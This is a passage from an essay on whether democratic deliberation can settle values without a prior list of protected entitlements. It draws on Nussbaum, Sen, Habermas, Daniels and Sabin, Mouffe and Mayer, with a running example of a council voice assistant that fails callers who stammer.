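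Nussbaum could object to both versions of the panel's decision. Her list includes adequate shelter and being treated as a person of equal worth, and people remain entitled to both even if they stop expecting them. But the list also illustrates Sen's worry. Its item on equal worth requires protection from discrimination based on race, sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, caste, religion and national origin, but does not mention disability. Nussbaum discusses disability at length in the same paper, so the omission hardly shows indifference, but a resident who stammers would have noticed it quickly.

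Sen's answer to the panel is less definite. He could say that it should consult more widely, including people outside the borough who are less used to its habits. He also distinguishes the opportunities people have from the fairness of the process. Women tend to live longer than men who receive the same care, so a government could equalise lifespans by giving women less medical attention. Sen thinks fair treatment could sensibly override equality here. A similar argument might protect the callers, but it relies on a judgement about what fair treatment is that Sen reached before any public discussion of the matter.

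Nussbaum and Sen are closer than the debate suggests. Nussbaum describes her list as open-ended and expects to revise it, so it is not fixed in the sense used here. She leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislature and courts. She also distinguishes justifying the list from imposing it, and would not force it on a country that rejects it. Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, recalls comparing the capabilities each had mentioned by 1995 and finding 12 in common, 13 that only Nussbaum named and one that only Sen did. Crocker later thought the count misleading, because Nussbaum prescribes her items while Sen only offers illustrations. Nussbaum and Sen disagree mainly about whether a philosopher can call a society unjust before its public has discussed the matter.

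It is also unclear where Nussbaum's items come from. She appeals to human dignity, but Crocker objects that dignity plays no part in selecting them. It is hard to see, for example, why the dignity of someone with advanced dementia should depend on being able to play. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that the list had hardly changed after years of discussions across cultures, and Frances Stewart thought it reflected the values of a typical American liberal. Nussbaum may have good answers about particular items, but someone who rejects one will want a more specific reason than dignity.

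### What a fair discussion needs beforehand

In *Making Capability Lists* (2011), the philosopher Rutger Claassen sides with Nussbaum. He argues that people who want the public to choose the capabilities must first say what counts as a democratic choice, which takes philosophy. The participants have to be equals in some sense. For someone who measures equality in capabilities, this means they need certain capabilities before the discussion starts, such as being able to understand the issue and speak without fear. If a philosopher specifies these, the public has not chosen the whole list, but if nobody does, the procedure may be unfair.

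This is a good argument for having some list, but it does not show that the list should be Nussbaum's. Hers includes access to nature, for example, which nobody needs in order to take part in a meeting about a telephone line. Still, the list of what people need to take part may be longer than it looks. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people can be equal citizens only if they also have adequate health, education, self-respect and fair economic conditions. Someone who works two jobs and depends on a landlord's goodwill may have a seat on the panel but little chance to oppose the landlord.

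Claassen also denies that a philosopher who writes a list bypasses democracy, since the philosopher can offer it to the public as one citizen's proposal, which others may reject. That seems right, and it fits what Nussbaum says about her own list. But the list is then an argument within public discussion, so it protects the callers only if the panel finds it convincing.

In *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, Jansson (2016) challenges Sen's claim to leave the content open. He argues that Sen assumes deliberation is valuable before any deliberation has led to that conclusion. Sen wants people to examine their preferences critically and hear other points of view, so he already values personal autonomy and the abilities it requires. This is a form of perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Sen's ideal also rules out other ways of deciding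 what to value, such as deferring to a religious text or one's grandmother. Jansson thinks Sen can keep the ideal but should admit to having it.

Nussbaum suggests a partial reply when she mentions the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but can still support other people's right to vote. Similarly, someone can accept open discussion as a way of making public decisions without living a life of critical reflection. A resident who always follows her priest's advice could join the panel and say so. But even if the procedure tolerates her way of life, it would still put her at a disadvantage, because the others would expect a reason that does not depend on her faith.

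The Belgian-born economist and philosopher Ingrid Robeyns takes a more practical approach. She thinks that different purposes need different lists and proposes rules for drawing them up, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

- State every item explicitly, so that people can discuss it.
- Explain and defend the method that produced the list.
- Make the items as general or specific as the purpose requires.
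- For policy or research, write an ideal list first and then a practical one.
- Include everything important, and do not include items that reduce to others.

If the borough's ideal list included a sense of belonging and its practical list dropped it for lack of data, residents could compare the two and see what was missing and why. The Turing Institute's SUM Values are stated explicitly, but the method behind them is less convincing, because they only loosely fit the hazards they were supposedly derived from. Robeyns's rules would make such choices easier to criticise, though nobody can apply the last one without already having a view of what is important.

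### What people accept when they argue

*Our greatest intellectual is gone* (Langwallner, 2026), an obituary of Jürgen Habermas, credits him with defending reasoned dialogue for more than six decades. Habermas gave a bolder reply to the objection than the writers on capabilities did. He thought that people who argue with one another have already accepted the conditions of fair discussion, whatever else they believe.

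The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of these conditions: everyone who can speak and act may take part, they may all question or introduce any claim and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Habermas identified such rules by looking for performative contradictions, in which what people say conflicts with what they must assume to say it. For example, "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert it, because asserting something implies believing it. An official who says "we convinced the tenants by keeping them out of the room" makes a similar mistake, because excluding people does not convince them.

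This also seems to apply to anyone who argues that sincerity has no special importance, because they expect others to take their argument as sincere and judge it on its merits. If Habermas is right, step 5 of the objection fails, because nobody can argue against the procedural values without relying on them.

From this starting point, Habermas developed his discourse principle. In its later form, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. A second principle covers moral norms, which are valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects that everyone following them would have on each person's interests and values. Habermas wanted real people to test norms together, because an official working alone may fail to imagine some of the residents' objections.

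Critics point out that the rules govern people only while they are trying to convince one another. A council can answer residents' questions honestly and then do as it likes, or decline to discuss the matter at all. Habermas replied that nobody in a modern society can avoid communicating altogether. That is true, but someone who talks honestly to friends has not agreed to consult strangers about a telephone line.

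The step from rules of argument to a moral principle is also weak. Habermas tried to derive the second principle from the rules and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and that he gradually added stronger premises. Seyla Benhabib, a sympathetic critic, proposed justifying the discourse principle by openly adding two moral premises, "universal respect" and "egalitarian reciprocity". Leslie and colleagues include very similar wording in their conditions for deliberation. If Benhabib is right, people bring these values to the discussion, as the objection claims.

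Habermas relied on a theory of modernisation in which societies learn over time, and Amy Allen and Enrique Dussel accuse him of treating European modernity as the most advanced stage. The charge matters for guidance meant to suit people from many cultures. If correct, it would weaken the claim that every speaker has already accepted the rules of discussion, though it would not show that the rules are wrong.

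Habermas's principle gives grounds for objecting when the panel votes 22 to 2. The two who stammer are among the people affected, so the norm is valid only if they could agree to it too, and a majority vote cannot establish that. The second version is harder to object to because the two did agree. Habermas would have to say that they would have refused in a properly rational discussion. Knowing this requires judging which losses people could reasonably accept, which comes close to judging the decision itself. In politics, Habermas relied on individual rights as well as discussion. He held that these rights and government by the people are equally basic, so neither simply follows from the other.

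### Values that people can revise

The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accept much of the objection. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), they defended deliberation with openly moral principles, under which citizens should give one another reasons they can all accept, do so in public, and answer to everyone a decision binds. They added principles about results, which protect basic liberties, basic opportunities such as healthcare and housing, and a fair chance at jobs. They described all these principles as provisional, meaning citizens may challenge and revise them through further deliberation.

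Gutmann and Thompson use Oregon's health plan to show why principles about results matter. Around 1990, the state planned to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer treatments. Officials held public meetings across the state to find out what residents valued. Gutmann and Thompson objected that the plan asked some poor people to give up treatment so that other poor people could have insurance, while richer residents gave up nothing. A better discussion of which treatments to fund would not have removed that injustice. They did credit the process with making legislators face the consequences, after which the legislators found more money for the programme.

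They could make a similar objection to the voice assistant, since the panel lets 0.5% of callers lose a basic opportunity for everyone else's convenience. The objection comes from their principles about results, so they have a substantive list. They can fairly reply that the list is not fixed. That reply answers the charge of dogmatism, but not the charge that deliberation relies on disputed values.

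Revision also has a limit, because some revisions make later ones harder. A panel that mistakenly ranks parks above car parks can correct itself next year. But if it decides that people who stammer slow the meetings down and should stay away, the people most likely to point out the mistake will no longer be there. It would therefore be reasonable to protect inclusion more strongly than an ordinary policy, even if nothing is beyond question. Requiring a two-thirds vote would not be enough here, because 22 of 24 would easily exceed it. The excluded people would need somewhere else to appeal.

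### Rationing healthcare

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, designed a procedure with such an appeal in the late 1990s. They were concerned with American insurers that refused to pay for treatments. People disagree about how much priority the sickest patients should get over those who would benefit more, and no accepted principle settles the matter. Daniels and Sabin therefore proposed "accountability for reasonableness", which sets four conditions:

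- **Publicity:** the organisation publishes its decisions and its reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other conditions.

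The best-known test of the approach is probably in England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service should fund. NICE endorsed the approach in its 2008 guidance on social value judgements. It publishes its reasoning and has an appeal process. Also in 2008, the Court of Appeal found that NICE had treated the makers of an Alzheimer's drug unfairly by giving them only a read-only copy of the spreadsheet model behind its advice, so they could not change the assumptions to see how the results changed. A resident who receives an explanation of an AI system but cannot test it is in a similar position.

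People did not always accept the results of a good procedure. After public anger about cancer drugs that NICE had turned down, the government set up a separate fund for them in 2011. The fund spent more than £1 billion before the government reformed it in 2016 and gave NICE a central role. Many patients who wanted the drugs cared more about getting them than about the four conditions, though they did not necessarily reject the conditions.

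Researchers also tried the approach in districts of Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia from 2006. Stephen Maluka and colleagues reported that health managers in one Tanzanian district welcomed it and became more open about their priorities. But the managers depended on the national government for money and instructions, and many residents did not know that they could challenge a decision. An appeal process is of little use under either condition.

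In 2020 the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong suggested using the same conditions to choose between competing definitions of algorithmic fairness. His proposal would suit the dispute about the council's fraud classifier. If the council published its choice and the reasons for it, an honest claimant would at least know what to challenge.

The conditions help the callers less. The council could publish the panel's reasons, and nobody could call shorter waits and more rooms irrelevant. The two who lost could appeal, but without new evidence they might well lose again. Daniels and Sabin could say that fair-minded people would not let a public service abandon disabled callers to save money. That is a plausible view of fairness, but then the minority's protection comes from what "fair-minded" means, and the four conditions add only a way to enforce it.

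### Politics without consensus

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks the search for a rational consensus is a mistake. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that every consensus reflects the power of some people over others and leaves somebody out. Describing it as the result of reason makes the losers look unreasonable and makes the decision harder to challenge. She would rather have open conflict between adversaries, who try to defeat one another but accept each other's right to keep fighting, than hostility between enemies who want to destroy each other.

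Mouffe's view corrects a weakness in deliberation. A report that the panel "reached agreement" would hide the two members who voted against the plan. On her view, they should keep campaigning, and the council should treat its decision as a temporary victory for one side. Like Young, she accepts passion as part of politics.

But Mouffe also relies on common values. Her adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality and disagree about what these mean, so someone who denies that people are equal is excluded from the contest. Her approach also gives the council no way to decide what to do next week, and open conflict tends to favour large or well-organised groups. The affected callers are only one in 200, so they may keep every right to oppose the voice assistant and still lose each time.

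### A protected floor

The panel's procedure could protect these callers by giving them a veto. But if everyone affected has a veto, a landlord can block a rule against damp flats, and anyone who prefers the forty-minute wait to the alternative can keep it in place. If only some people have one, the council must decide whose interests are serious enough, which is a judgement about values. A veto would not help in the second version, because the two people who stammer voted for the plan. Without some standard for results, a procedure gives grounds for rejecting a decision only because of how people reached it.

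A common compromise is to protect a short list of basic entitlements and leave everything else to deliberation. Constitutional democracies do something similar when they combine elected parliaments with enforceable rights. To help the callers, the list would have to include access to essential services, and someone outside the panel would have to enforce it. The panel could still choose the voice assistant, but only if these callers had another way to reach the council.

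*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes combining user choice with fixed rules in AI systems. Communities would write "value profiles", which describe their values, rights and duties in a form that software can read. Users would choose which profiles apply in each situation, and the AI system would follow them. Someone might choose a strict profile for a family chat and a freer one for political news. People who disliked their community's profile could leave and write a modified version. All of this would happen within non-negotiable rules drawn from human rights, existing laws and widely accepted norms, such as protecting children.

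One of Mayer's examples is a rule that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up. An AI system that designs web pages would have to follow this rule for any user whose profile included it. The rule is more precise than an instruction to respect autonomy, and a user can easily check whether the system complied. In another example, a police department publishes the priorities of its crime-prediction software, with violent crime weighted at ten and minor offences at one. Officials could test a product against these priorities before buying it.

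The proposal works best where people can each have their own settings, such as different profiles for reading the news. A planning decision about a garden, however, has to be the same for all residents. The police example has the same limitation, because the department writes the profile and residents have to live with it. Mayer would resolve conflicts between users in a shared space with rules set in advance, but doesn't explain in detail how to choose them. Nobody has tested the framework. Mayer acknowledges that large, well-funded communities might dominate small ones and that minorities would need protection.

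Describing rules as both non-negotiable and democratically legitimate also creates some tension. The public's approval means little unless it can reject the rules, and rules it can reject are negotiable. The tension largely disappears if the rules bind users and companies day to day but the public can change them through a slower process. Even so, Mayer's floor includes hate speech laws and a commitment to ecological sustainability, and democracies disagree about both. Nussbaum notes that free speech rules that suit Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. A floor with many contested items would become the kind of list that Sen and Leslie and colleagues reject.

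One reasonable test for including an item in the floor is whether people who lost it could still challenge later decisions. Someone who cannot contact the council, understand what it has done or appeal to an independent body will find it hard to correct any other mistake. The floor should also rule out serious and irreversible harms, because later discussion cannot repair them. This test would protect the callers but would not settle how many flats to build on a garden. It is still a moral standard, and someone who cares only about total welfare could reject it.

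The public can also help to write the floor. For *Disadvantage* (2007), the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people in Britain and Israel, and those who work with them, about Nussbaum's list. The revised list included being able to live within the law, since some people are so poor that they can hardly avoid breaking it, a problem that a philosopher with a salary might overlook. But interviews alone would not be enough, because the two people in the second version of the story might not mention the telephone line.

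A floor does not prevent all unfairness. If the council kept one operator and callers who stammer had to wait an hour while everyone else got an immediate answer, those callers would have access to the service but would get worse service than others. The items in the floor can also conflict, as when one resident's freedom of speech exposes another to harassment, so courts or officials will have to interpret them.

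In a real borough like this one, part of the floor is already law. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and no panel can vote to release a council from that duty. People can still disagree about what is reasonable. A separate number with a human operator might be enough, or the council might need to accept text messages, and callers who stammer are likely to know which would work.
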